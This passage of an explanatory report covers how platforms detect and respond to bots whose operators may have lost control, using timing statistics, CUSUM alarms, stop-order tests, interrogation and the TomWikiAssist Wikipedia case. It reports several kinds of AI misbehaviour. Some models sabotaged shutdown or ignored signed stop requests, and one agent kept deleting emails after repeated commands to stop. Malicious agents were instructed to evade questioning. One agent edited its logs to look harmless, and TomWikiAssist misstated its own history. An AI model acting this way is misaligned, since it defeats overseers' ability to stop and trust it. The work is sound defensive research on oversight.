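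Eziz looked for the four-hour rhythm in comments across the whole site and found at most weak evidence of it. This does not refute Li, because thousands of agents could each keep a strict four-hour schedule and their combined activity would still look almost even if they started at different times.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to a replication. It applied Li's limit of 1.0 to 10,659 Moltbook agents and flagged 2,142 (20.1%) as human-influenced. However, only about 4,200 agents had enough posts for the calculation, and about half of those were flagged, which is the fairer comparison with Li's 54.8%. A second test, which looked for signs such as quiet nights and silences of more than 12 hours, flagged only 942 agents. Quiet nights are also doubtful evidence, since Shapira and colleagues note that an operator can restrict OpenClaw's regular checks to certain hours.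 The study had no known cases to compare against, so it can't show which test was more accurate.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that researchers ran on Moltbook themselves, so the researchers knew who was directing them. The agents were scheduled to run every 20 minutes for a week, which allows 504 runs, but each completed only about 400. When runs failed because of server or rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They therefore changed the timing without choosing what the agents said.

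### What regular timing does show

Posts at regular intervals are good evidence of a schedule, but a person can write a week of posts on Sunday and have a script publish them every four hours. A person can also decide in advance what an agent will promote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the configuration files of Moltbook's agents, so a harmful post doesn't necessarily reflect the agent's own intent.

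*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of more than two million Moltbook posts, accepts that outsiders can't tell whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which adapts Li's measure to online markets, uses the more careful label "automation-consistent behavior".

Even a perfect test for automation wouldn't show whether a bot is under its operator's control. The forum learns more from a change in the coefficient than from a low value, which is normal for a healthy scheduled bot. If FernFinder's coefficient has been close to 0.94 for months and suddenly falls to 0.03, something has replaced its usual method of timing posts, and the forum can ask Maria what changed.

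### A running-total alarm

The forum now needs a rule for which departures to flag, and the simplest is to flag any day that is far from the average. Suppose FernFinder averages 6 posts a day with a standard deviation of 2, and the forum flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average, so more than 12 posts. Days of 10, 11 and 12 posts would all pass, although three such days in a row would be very strange.

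A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches this pattern by adding up small departures. E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to monitor production. According to Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, its main use is to detect gradual shifts. The formula is:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

S is the running total, which starts at zero, and z is today's departure from the average, measured in standard deviations. The forum subtracts an allowance, k, each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The "max" stops the total from falling below zero, so a quiet month can't cancel out a later surge. When the total passes a threshold, h, the alarm goes off. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to a statistics program, calls k the "reference value" and h the "decision interval".

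With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, FernFinder's three busy days look like this:

| Day | Posts | z | z − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The total passes 5 on the third day and triggers the alarm. A smaller change takes longer to detect. If FernFinder settled at exactly 8 posts a day, the total would grow by 0.5 a day and pass the threshold on the eleventh day. At exactly 7 posts a day, it would stay at zero because the allowance would cover the whole increase. The forum can keep a second total for unusually quiet days, which might show that a bot has lost its server or its access to a model.

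A lower threshold gives faster warnings but more false alarms. The statistics software company SigmaXL calculates that, with an allowance of 0.5, a threshold of about 4.77 produces one false alarm per 370 observations on average. If a forum checks a single feature of each bot daily, that is about one false alarm a year for one bot, or nearly three a day for 1,000 bots. The calculation assumes that the data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Posts often come in bursts, so the real number of false alarms could be higher.

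The same method works for features other than rate. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the reasoning of language models, gives the general version. This version replaces z − k with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the new observation is if behaviour has changed, divided by how likely it is if behaviour is normal.

For example, suppose 1% of FernFinder's posts normally link to a shop, and the forum expects about 50% to link to one if someone has hijacked the account to sell things. Each post with a shop link adds the natural logarithm of 0.50/0.01, or about 3.9, to the total. Each post without one subtracts about 0.7. With a threshold of 5, one link wouldn't raise the alarm, but two in a row would. The forum has to guess what a hijacker would do before it can use this version, and a hijacker who behaves differently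 may go undetected.

### Changes with innocent causes

An alarm means the numbers have changed, but many changes have nothing to do with whether the operator has control of the bot. Moltbook caused some of the largest changes. On 8 February 2026 it introduced limits for agents in their first 24 hours, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average new agent's first-day actions fell by 88%, from about 33 to 4. Around 1 March the site rewrote its instructions and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts then fell by 48%, though the researchers had only four days of data after that change.

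A forum that compared each Moltbook agent only with its own past behaviour would have raised thousands of alarms at once. Comparing the agents with similar bots would have shown that the cause was probably something they shared. These were before-and-after comparisons, so other events may have contributed, but a moderator could have used the timing to decide where to look first.

Some innocent changes affect only one bot. If Maria switches FernFinder to a new model, its tone, post length and timing may change overnight. Lugoloobi and colleagues could often tell models apart by their timing. New instructions are more likely to alter its topics or targets. A thief could also cause any of these changes, so the forum would need evidence beyond the bot's behaviour to find the cause.

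The forum can avoid some false alarms by measuring behaviour relative to demand. If a newspaper reports a new fern disease and members ask three times as many questions, FernFinder may post three times as often. Its posting rate would look alarming, but the share of fern questions it answers would be unchanged.

Once the forum has confirmed that a change is innocent, it needs a new baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that one may have to suspend old statistical guarantees and rebuild them from new data after a detector signals a break. Rebuilding FernFinder's baseline before hearing from Maria would be risky, because the forum could record a thief's behaviour as normal.

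### Slow drift

A baseline that the forum updates automatically has the same weakness. Suppose the forum recalculates FernFinder's average each month from the previous month's posts, and FernFinder posts 7 times a day in the first month, 8 in the second and so on. Each month is half a standard deviation above the last, so the increase never exceeds the allowance and the running total stays at zero. After a year, FernFinder is posting 18 times a day, three times its original rate, and the alarm has never gone off.

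Such drift can be unintentional. An agent that edits its own instruction file and adds to its memory may change a little each week. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists other possible sources of drift, including the prompts, the model, the tools and feedback from users. It also cites research suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. A forum that never updated its baseline would keep receiving alarms about changes it had already accepted.

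The forum can keep a recent baseline to detect sudden changes and an older one to detect gradual changes. The older one would come from a period when Maria had confirmed that the bot was behaving normally. In the example above, it would trigger an alert on the eleventh day of the second month. The forum would replace this baseline only after checking with Maria again.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool for detecting when an agent drifts from its intended role, includes a check of this kind. It compares incoming prompts with stored examples of wanted and unwanted patterns, and users label its alerts as right or wrong. Before the tool adopts a revised set of examples, it tests the old and new sets to catch updates that would make detection worse. The tool's developers set its alert thresholds on only 100 synthetic prompts, so it may perform differently with real ones. It also needs access to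 the agent's prompts, which makes it more useful to an operator like Maria than to the forum.

### Accounts with no history

Many accounts never post enough to have a baseline of their own. Li couldn't score 82% of Moltbook's agents because they had posted fewer than five times. Even five posts give only four gaps between posts, and one late post can change the result completely. Accounts may also become inactive quickly. In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped before the last two days of the 40-day period.

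For a new bot, the forum can start with the average of similar bots and give more weight to the bot's own record as it grows. Suppose similar bots average 6 posts a day and a newcomer averages 12 in its first 5 days. If the forum counts the group's average as 15 days of evidence, it estimates the newcomer's normal rate as (5 × 12 + 15 × 6) ÷ 20, or 7.5 posts a day. After 60 days at the same rate, the estimate would be 10.8. The figure of 15 days is a judgement, and a larger one would make the forum slower to accept that a bot differs from its group.

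This method can't protect a forum from someone who creates a bot to misuse it. That person could have the bot behave well for a month to establish a harmless baseline, or behave badly from the start so that bad behaviour looks normal. Fixed limits don't depend on a bot's history. For example, Moltbook's rules allowed a new agent only 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours, which limited the damage it could do before anyone knew its normal behaviour.

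## Weighing contextual evidence that an operator has lost control

Suppose FernFinder, after months of identifying ferns, starts advertising fertiliser, and the forum's running-total alarm goes off. The alarm would go off whether a thief had taken control of the bot or its owner had found a sponsor. To tell which happened, moderators need contextual evidence, meaning facts beyond the behaviour pattern, such as recent logins and what Maria tells them on the phone.

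### Seven explanations for a change

Maria may have given the bot new instructions. New instructions can also come from a website the bot follows, as when Moltbook rewrote the instruction files that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared.

A software fault or its repair can also change a bot's behaviour suddenly. When an update partly repaired the unreliable scheduler in the study by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider might have seen an unexplained burst of activity.

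A thief may have hijacked the account, or the bot's behaviour may have drifted while Maria wasn't supervising it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, describes gradual drift as the common failure in realistic settings.

An orphaned bot may drift in the same way, with nobody left to correct it. Organisations do lose track of their agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents on their systems. Many of those agents may not be orphaned, though, since someone in another department could be running them.

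The bot may be resisting its operator. In one set of experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%, one of the lowest rates among the types of misbehaviour tested.

Finally, a person may be typing the advertisements and posing as a bot.

The table shows what moderators would expect to find in each case.

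| Explanation | Declared purpose | Logins and credentials | Operator's other activity | Replies to notices | After the operator's stop order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Out of date, but the operator can update it | No unexplained change | Normal | Prompt, with details that match the change | Stops |
| Software fault | Unchanged, but the bot repeats itself or posts nonsense | No change, or a recent software update | Normal | Surprised, then a repair | Usually stops, but may restart |
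| Hijacked bot | Posts serve someone else's purpose | Often a new address, key or contact email | Normal, perhaps with complaints about a lockout | A denial, or a false reply from the thief | May continue |
| Unsupervised bot | Posts drift away from it | No change | Normal | Late and surprised | Stops |
| Orphaned bot | Posts may still fit it | No renewals | None anywhere | None | Nobody can give the order |
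| Bot resisting its operator | Posts may still fit it | Perhaps new keys or jobs that the bot created | Normal | Prompt, reporting failed attempts to stop it | Continues, at least until the operator tries another method |
| Person posing as a bot | Posts fit whatever the person wants | Perhaps browser logins in place of a program's | Often at the same hours as the "bot" | Evasive, or in the bot's voice | Stops if the person chooses |

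Moderators learn most from evidence that helps them tell the remaining explanations apart. The advertisements don't, because either a thief or a new sponsor could explain them. A new key makes theft more likely, but Maria would also need one if she moved the bot to another server. Unchanged credentials don't rule out hijacking, because an outsider can plant text in an agent's memory without logging in.

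Maria's other activity helps moderators tell an unsupervised bot from an orphaned one. If she posted holiday photos from her personal account yesterday, she is probably alive and reachable. Her reply to them is more useful if they can check it. "I added a sponsor on Tuesday at noon" is good evidence of new instructions if the advertisements began that afternoon. They can learn little from "Everything is fine", which an agent with access to her email could have written.

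### The stop-order test

The strongest evidence comes from asking the operator to stop the bot and then watching what the bot does, because this tests the operator's control directly. The forum has to confirm that the order to stop came from the operator.

For FernFinder, the test could work like this:

1. A moderator phones Maria on her registered number and asks her to confirm her identity by logging in to her personal account.
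2. Maria stops the bot in her usual way and tells the moderator exactly what she did and when.
3. The forum leaves the bot's account open, so that a block can't be the reason for any silence.
4. Moderators wait until a running bot would almost certainly have posted.
5. Maria restarts the bot at a time the moderators choose.

How long to wait depends on how often the bot posts. If FernFinder were still running, with a one-in-eight chance of posting at each half-hourly check, the chance of silence would be 77% over one hour, 20% over six hours and about 0.2% over a full day. An hour's pause would therefore prove very little. The restart helps rule out a coincidence, such as the server failing just as Maria gave the order.

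A forum can't leave a bot running for a day if it is doing serious harm, so the test suits a case of bad gardening advice better than one of malicious software.

Authentication matters because some agents obey strangers. Perez recounts a case from the study by Shapira and colleagues in which someone changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. The shutdown did not show that the owner could stop the agent.

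Other agents ignore genuine orders. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and tested how seven models responded. Across 63,000 tests, the models could use a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks.

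The researchers also ran a smaller experiment without the signature check. Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%. When they hid unauthorised stop requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none. Gemini had been much better than Qwen at obeying genuine requests, so a model's willingness to stop can also make it easier for a stranger to stop.

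Moderators still need to watch the bot after an authenticated shutdown order. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 60.8% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the signature. On the other two sets of tasks, most agents that failed to comply kept working without registering a refusal. Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to each request, and they note that a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't show that the shutdown lasts. They tested only software tasks, so their failure rates may not apply to a forum bot.

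An operator may also be able to stop an agent that ignores messages. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an OpenClaw agent had tried to delete her emails without asking for her approval, as she had told it to do. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when the software condensed its conversation, and it continued despite repeated commands to stop. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and ended the program there.

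This worked because, as Perez explains, a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out, and people can stop that program like any other software. If an operator's chat message fails, the operator should try stopping the program before anyone concludes that the bot is out of control.

### How the test can mislead

A bot may keep posting for a while even though the stop order worked. Perez points out that a halted system can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. In OpenClaw, typing "/stop" in a chat cancels that session's current work, its queue and any helper agents still running. But according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, commands that an agent deliberately started in the background continue, and cleanup may not be immediate after the software acknowledges a request.

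The wording of the operator's order to stop also matters. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that cancel a run when sent alone, including "stop" and "please stop". By default, other messages sent during a run only guide the model. If Maria types "stop recommending fertiliser and go back to ferns", the run continues and the model has to interpret her request. A moderator who hears only that she "told it to stop" could wrongly conclude that the bot resisted her.

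Several copies of a bot may also be running. Maria might stop FernFinder on her new server and forget that an old laptop is still running it. The forum would see the posts continue, even though she could stop them by closing the laptop. If each copy has its own key, the forum can tell her which one is still active.

An operator who pretends that a bot acts alone may also lie about having ordered it to stop. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar temptation for companies. The forum can make this lie harder by providing its own stop page, which the bot must check before posting. The forum would then have a record of whether the operator gave the order, though not of whether the bot's software acted on it.

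Operators can fake a failed test much more easily than a successful one. If a bot stops and restarts at times the moderators chose, the person on the phone can almost certainly control it. That person might still be a thief who has taken over Maria's phone number, or someone who has been typing the posts all along.

The forum can't run the test if nobody answers. Moltbook's key reset, which Li used to check the timing classes, was nearly a substitute. After the reset, an orphaned bot would have stayed offline because it had nobody to reconnect it, but so would a bot whose owner had lost interest.

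### Why most alarms are false

A detector of AI agents can wrongly flag as many people as it correctly flags bots, and the rarer the condition it looks for, the larger the share of its flags that are wrong. People tend to overlook the base rate, which here is the share of bots that are out of their operators' control.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this point to computer security in 2000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every case, about 100 healthy people will test positive for each person with the disease.

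The same calculation works for bots. In this invented example, 20 of a platform's 100,000 bots are out of control. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The moderators then look for two pieces of contextual evidence:

- **A new key in the week before the alarm.** This applies to 30% of the bots that are out of control and 10% of the others, so it is 3 times likelier under loss of control.
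- **Posts that continue for a day after an authenticated stop order.** This applies to 80% of the bots that are out of control and 4% of the others, so it is 20 times likelier under loss of control.

| Bots remaining | Out of control | Under control | Share out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| Those that set off the alarm | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Those that also have a new key | 5.4 | About 100 | 5.1% |
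| Those that also fail the stop-order test | 4.3 | About 4 | 52% |

About 18 of the 1,018 alarms are real, so the probability that a flagged bot is out of control is about 1.8%. A new key raises that probability to 5.1%, and a failed stop order then raises it to about 52%.

A moderator can do the same calculation with odds, the number of real cases divided by the number of false ones. The odds after the alarm are 18 to 1,000, or 0.018. Multiplying by 3 and then by 20 gives 1.08, and dividing 1.08 by 2.08 converts the odds to a probability of 52%.

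With a better detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other bots, an alarm would have about a 15% chance of being real before anyone looked at the context. Research on detecting intruders in computer networks suggests that such a low rate would be hard to achieve. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors had false alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real cases. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* recommends accepting more false alarms and having people sort through them.

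The result also depends heavily on the base rate. The same evidence would give a probability of about 92% if 200 bots were out of control instead of 20, and about 10% if only 2 were. No source cited here measures the real figure. Perez notes that real-world base rates don't exist even for resistance to shutdown, which is only one way of losing control. Moderators can still use rough probabilities, as the software developer Scott Shambaugh did when he tried to work out who was behind MJ Rathbun, but they should try several base rates before relying on the answer.

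### When two pieces of evidence overlap

Multiplying by 3 and then by 20 is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among bots that are out of control and among bots that are under control. Within each group, a new key must not make a failed stop order any more or less likely.

The signs that an operator has lost control may not be independent. Suppose Maria moves FernFinder to a new server, creates a new key for it and forgets to shut down the old copy on her laptop. The move explains both the new key and the posts that continue after her stop order, so counting them as separate evidence overstates the case against the bot.

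In the example, about 100 bots that were still under control had set off the alarm and had a new key. The calculation assumed that 4 of them would fail the stop-order test. If forgotten copies made 20 of them fail, a failed test would be only 4 times as likely under loss of control as under control, and the final probability of loss of control would be about 18% instead of 52%.

Moderators can reduce this problem by asking whether one ordinary event could explain everything they have found. They should also avoid counting evidence that the detector has already used. If the new key helped set off the alarm, it shouldn't raise the probability again. The example also leaves out that reaching the operator at all makes an orphaned bot much less likely.

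### Bot-Mod: questioning the agent

A platform can also question the agent. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, built Bot-Mod, which does this and updates the probabilities of five possible intents. One is ordinary participation. The researchers class the other four as malicious: disguised promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda, coaxing others into revealing information or taking actions, and spam.

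Bot-Mod first uses a language model to read the agent's post and give each possible intent a probability. It then asks the agent up to three questions. One is an unexpected question about how the agent works, such as how it chose where to post. Another asks for details a moderator could check, such as the exact links the agent has shared. In the last, the moderator confidently claims that the agent is serving a goal outside the conversation and invites it to explain why that is wrong.

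For each intent, Bot-Mod tells the moderator's model to adopt that goal and calculates how likely the model would then be to produce the agent's exact words, rather than judging whether they sound honest. It compares this with how likely typical answers to that kind of question are under the model, then updates the probabilities. It stops early if the probability that the agent is malicious, or the probability that it is benign, reaches at least 98%. Bot-Mod treats the answers as independent given the intent, even though they come from one conversation.

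The researchers tested Bot-Mod on synthetic data based on Moltbook. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with open or hidden goals, and three small language models played the agents. The familiar cases came from seven Moltbook communities that the researchers also used to calibrate the system, and the unfamiliar ones came from six others.

| Result | Familiar communities | Unfamiliar communities |
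|---|---|---|
| Combined F1, from the post alone | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Combined F1, after questioning | 0.736 | 0.684 |
| Malicious agents caught | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| Benign agents wrongly flagged | 9.1% | 7.0% |

The combined F1 score measures how well the system detects malicious agents and, with less weight, how well it identifies their intent. Questioning improved the score on both sets, and Bot-Mod beat every existing method the researchers tried.

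It would still produce many false alarms on a real platform. More than 40% of the test cases were malicious, but suppose only 100 of a platform's 10,000 bots were. At the rates for familiar communities, it would flag about 67 bots correctly and 900 wrongly, so only about 7% of the flagged bots would be malicious.

In an evasion test, the researchers told malicious agents to behave benignly if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod caught 70.6% of these agents in familiar communities and 62.6% in unfamiliar ones, slightly more than without the instruction. The researchers suggest that abruptly claiming to be harmless makes an agent sound less like a genuine participant. When they had a language model judge the same kind of interview directly, the instruction lowered its detection rate by 11 to 13 percentage points. The instruction was a single sentence added to the prompts of small models, so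 a more capable agent with a better cover story might evade detection more often.

Bot-Mod infers an agent's purpose, but an operator can have full control of an agent with a bad purpose. Bot-Mod would probably flag a spammer's bot that the spammer can stop at any time, and pass an orphaned FernFinder that still gives honest advice about ferns. Al-Lawati and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories don't cover agents that accidentally cause harm while following benign instructions, as an unsupervised bot might. Bot-Mod could help with a suspected hijacking if it had found ordinary participation in an earlier interview and disguised promotion in a new one. But Maria could have caused the same change by accepting a sponsor.

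Asking the agent who controls it wouldn't solve this problem, because FernFinder can answer only from the text it receives, including the instruction file and its memory. If the file names Maria as the owner, the agent will probably name her whether she is watching, on holiday or dead. A thief could leave that line unchanged or tell the agent to repeat it. The answer is about equally likely whether or not Maria has lost control, so the moderator should multiply the odds by a number close to 1.

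## How platforms respond to a bot that may be out of control

A platform that suspects a bot is out of control has options ranging from writing to the operator to warning other companies. It usually has to choose before it knows who controls the bot, so it has to consider what happens if it is wrong. For example, if Maria's bot FernFinder starts advertising fertiliser on a forum, she may have found a sponsor, or a thief may have taken over the account. The forum needs a response that is reasonable in either case.

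### Eight responses

The table runs roughly from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | Evidence it calls for | What it stops | What it leaves running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the operator | An unexplained change | Nothing by itself | Everything | Send a follow-up message |
| Slow the account | An alarm that a moderator has looked into | Posts above the limit | The agent, and posts below the limit | Raise the limit |
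| Hold posts for review | Harmful posts, or no prompt reply from the operator | Publication of bad posts | The agent, which keeps submitting posts | Release the posts and close the queue |
| Demand verification | Doubt about who is behind the account | Use of the account, if the forum locks it until someone passes | The agent, and any stolen key that still works | Unlock the account |
| Suspend the account | Serious harm, a clear breach of the rules or a failed stop-order test | Everything the account does on the forum | The agent and its accounts elsewhere | Lift the suspension |
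| Revoke credentials | Signs that someone has copied a key or password | Every program that uses those credentials | The agent, and the account itself | Issue new credentials to the verified operator |
| Alert the host or model provider | Serious harm, with records the company can match to a customer | The machine or its access to a model, if the company acts | Copies on other machines, or agents that can switch to another provider | Withdraw the report and ask the company to restore service |
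| Warn other platforms | Confirmed harm that is likely to spread | Nothing until they act | The agent | Send a correction, which may not reach everyone |

How much evidence a platform needs before it responds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the platform with 100,000 bots in the earlier example suspended every bot that set off the alarm, it would suspend about 55 healthy bots for each one that was out of control. That makes sense only if stopping the one prevents more harm than 55 wrongful suspensions cause, which may be true of malicious software but not of bad gardening advice. If the platform suspended only the bots that set off the alarm, had a new key and failed the stop-order test, it would make roughly one mistake for each correct suspension.

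The forum doesn't need this calculation when a bot has clearly broken a rule. It can suspend FernFinder for posting malicious links whether Maria, a thief or nobody controls it.

Holding a bot's posts for review is often a good early response because it keeps them from the public while moderators continue to learn about the bot. Moderators can ask its operator to stop it and see whether new submissions end. Suspending the bot would prevent this test, since it would be silent whether or not its operator could stop it. However, the platform needs people to review the held posts, and it also has to hold private messages if the bot sends them.

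Revoking a key can disrupt the operator less than suspending the account. If a thief has copied FernFinder's key, the forum can cancel it and leave Maria's account in place. The forum has to verify Maria's identity before issuing a new key, because a thief who has changed the account's email address would otherwise receive it.

A host or model provider can stop more of the agent's activity than the forum can, but it first has to find the customer running the agent. A complaint that "FernFinder is misbehaving" gives it little to search for. The exact times and text of several posts, with the network address they came from, may be enough to identify the customer.

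A warning to other platforms is the hardest response to take back. The forum should describe what it saw, such as the shop links in the adverts, without blaming Maria. No standard channel exists for such warnings, but more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, have proposed one for security incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participants in their Shared AI Findings Exchange would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and preserve detailed records.

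### Saving records before deleting posts

Moderators who delete bad posts immediately may destroy the evidence of what caused them. If a member's comment contained hidden instructions that led the bot FernFinder to advertise fertiliser, investigators will need that comment more than the adverts. The forum can hide the comment and the adverts from the public while keeping private copies.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of factor in an incident: those in the system itself, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as planted instructions; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. To tell which apply, investigators may need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. The forum has only part of the activity log, so it should ask Maria to save the agent's transcripts, instruction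 file and memory before she resets anything.

After a serious incident, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether several copies colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The model provider may hold much of the evidence for this and may delete it within 30 days, so the forum should ask the provider early to keep it, though it may refuse.

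The forum's own copy should show which key and network address produced each post, any changes to the account's contact details, and all edits and deletions. One agent in the AI Security Institute's test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a copy of only the final version may be misleading. These records will also contain personal data about members who did nothing wrong, so the forum should limit who can read the records and set a date for deleting them.

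### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, volunteer editors on the English-language Wikipedia tried several of these responses on an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

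The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest history of the case, reports that the account began editing in the first week of March. The agent ran on OpenClaw and used Anthropic's Claude. It edited articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created new ones. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent named three articles, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", and insisted that it had chosen them itself. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that editors accepted some of its changes at first.

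On 6 March, Wikipedia volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated. The agent then identified itself as an AI, added a notice to its user page and said that it had not applied for approval as a bot. Wikipedia requires that approval, so editors could block the account without finding out who controlled it. Wikipedia did not generally ban AI-written article text until 20 March, but a guideline already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch.

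One editor posted a string of characters meant to halt the agent by triggering a safety feature in Claude. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked its account. A few days later, the second editor asked on the account's talk page what the account had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length the next day, giving the full name of its alleged operator.

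This put the editors in an awkward position, because Wikipedia forbids revealing a user's real identity. They couldn't tell whether the name was correct, or whether any person was responsible for disclosing it.

An editor posted the string again, but the agent kept writing. It made a formal complaint against the editor on its talk page, objecting to the word "clanker", an insult for robots, and calling the string targeted interference. It also called requests for its operator's identity an attack on a private person. The block kept it from using Wikipedia's noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file one there. It then lost access to its talk page.

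Accounts differ on whether the halting string worked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports only that it failed. The Wikipedian reports that it worked the first time, and that an editor later found evidence in public code that the operator had changed the agent between the two attempts. Even the first success is uncertain, because the agent was blocked soon afterward and may have gone silent for that reason. The string also works only on agents that use Claude and read the page where someone has posted it, so a platform can't rely on it to stop a bot.

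The agent kept posting on other sites. On 12 March it published a blog post on GitHub in which it accepted the block as fair but objected to the questioning. It also posted a warning on Moltbook to other agents about the string. In the blog post, the agent claimed it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but the account had begun only that month. Moderators should check an agent's account of its own history against the site's records.

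Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could add it reasonably well. According to Gizmodo's summary of the interview, he called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the halting string and to the editors' efforts to identify him. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the complaints on other sites may have been partly his idea.

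TomWikiAssist probably wasn't out of control. Jacobs gave it the task, someone apparently changed its code during the dispute, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Jacobs couldn't stop it. The editors couldn't have known this when they blocked it, and they didn't need to. One of them saw "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" between an AI agent and a person pretending to be one.

The block ended the agent's access to Wikipedia, but the agent still had a model, a machine to run on and accounts on other sites. To stop it completely, the editors would have needed help from Jacobs, his hosting provider or Anthropic.

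Editors learned even less about another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which they reported on 19 March. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections and make blocking by network address unreliable. The account went quiet and editors blocked it, but they couldn't tell from its inactivity whether an operator had stopped the agent or moved it elsewhere.

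### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit can't discuss each suspicious account at such length. It removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), though these include ordinary spam accounts as well as AI agents.

In March 2026, Reddit announced that from 31 March it would put a "Developer Platform App" label on the profiles of bots built with its own tools, and an "App" label on other automated accounts that it had identified or whose developers had registered them. Registration also gives Reddit a way to contact the developer, which would make it easier to notify a bot's operator. The company encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate, which would make it easier to suspend a bot without locking its owner out of their personal account.

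Reddit also said it might ask an account that shows signs of automation to prove that a person is behind it, and restrict the account if it fails. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit expected to do this only in "rare" cases. It would start with Face ID and passkeys (login credentials stored on a device that the user usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN). It was also considering outside services that check biometrics or government identity documents. Reddit prefers methods that don't reveal a user's real identity to the company.

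Proof that a person is behind an account doesn't show that the person controls the bot. Suppose a thief copies FernFinder's key and the forum asks for a human check. Maria unlocks her phone with her face and passes, while the thief's program keeps posting with the stolen key. If the thief has taken over the whole account and the check accepts any human, the thief can pass too. A passkey that Maria registered before the theft would be better evidence of her identity, but the forum would still need the stop-order test to find out whether she can stop the bot.

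Reddit's later measures have even less to do with an operator's control. In July, Chen reported in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) that the company was turning to AI for enforcement. In October, Reddit announced that people would have to log in to read the site. It plans to test this abroad in the last quarter of 2026 and extend it to everyone from 2027, as Gach reports in *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (2026). Reddit says the aim is to protect its posts from AI companies. The login requirement would also let it suspend the accounts of bots that only read pages, but bots that post already need accounts.

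### Hotlines for agents

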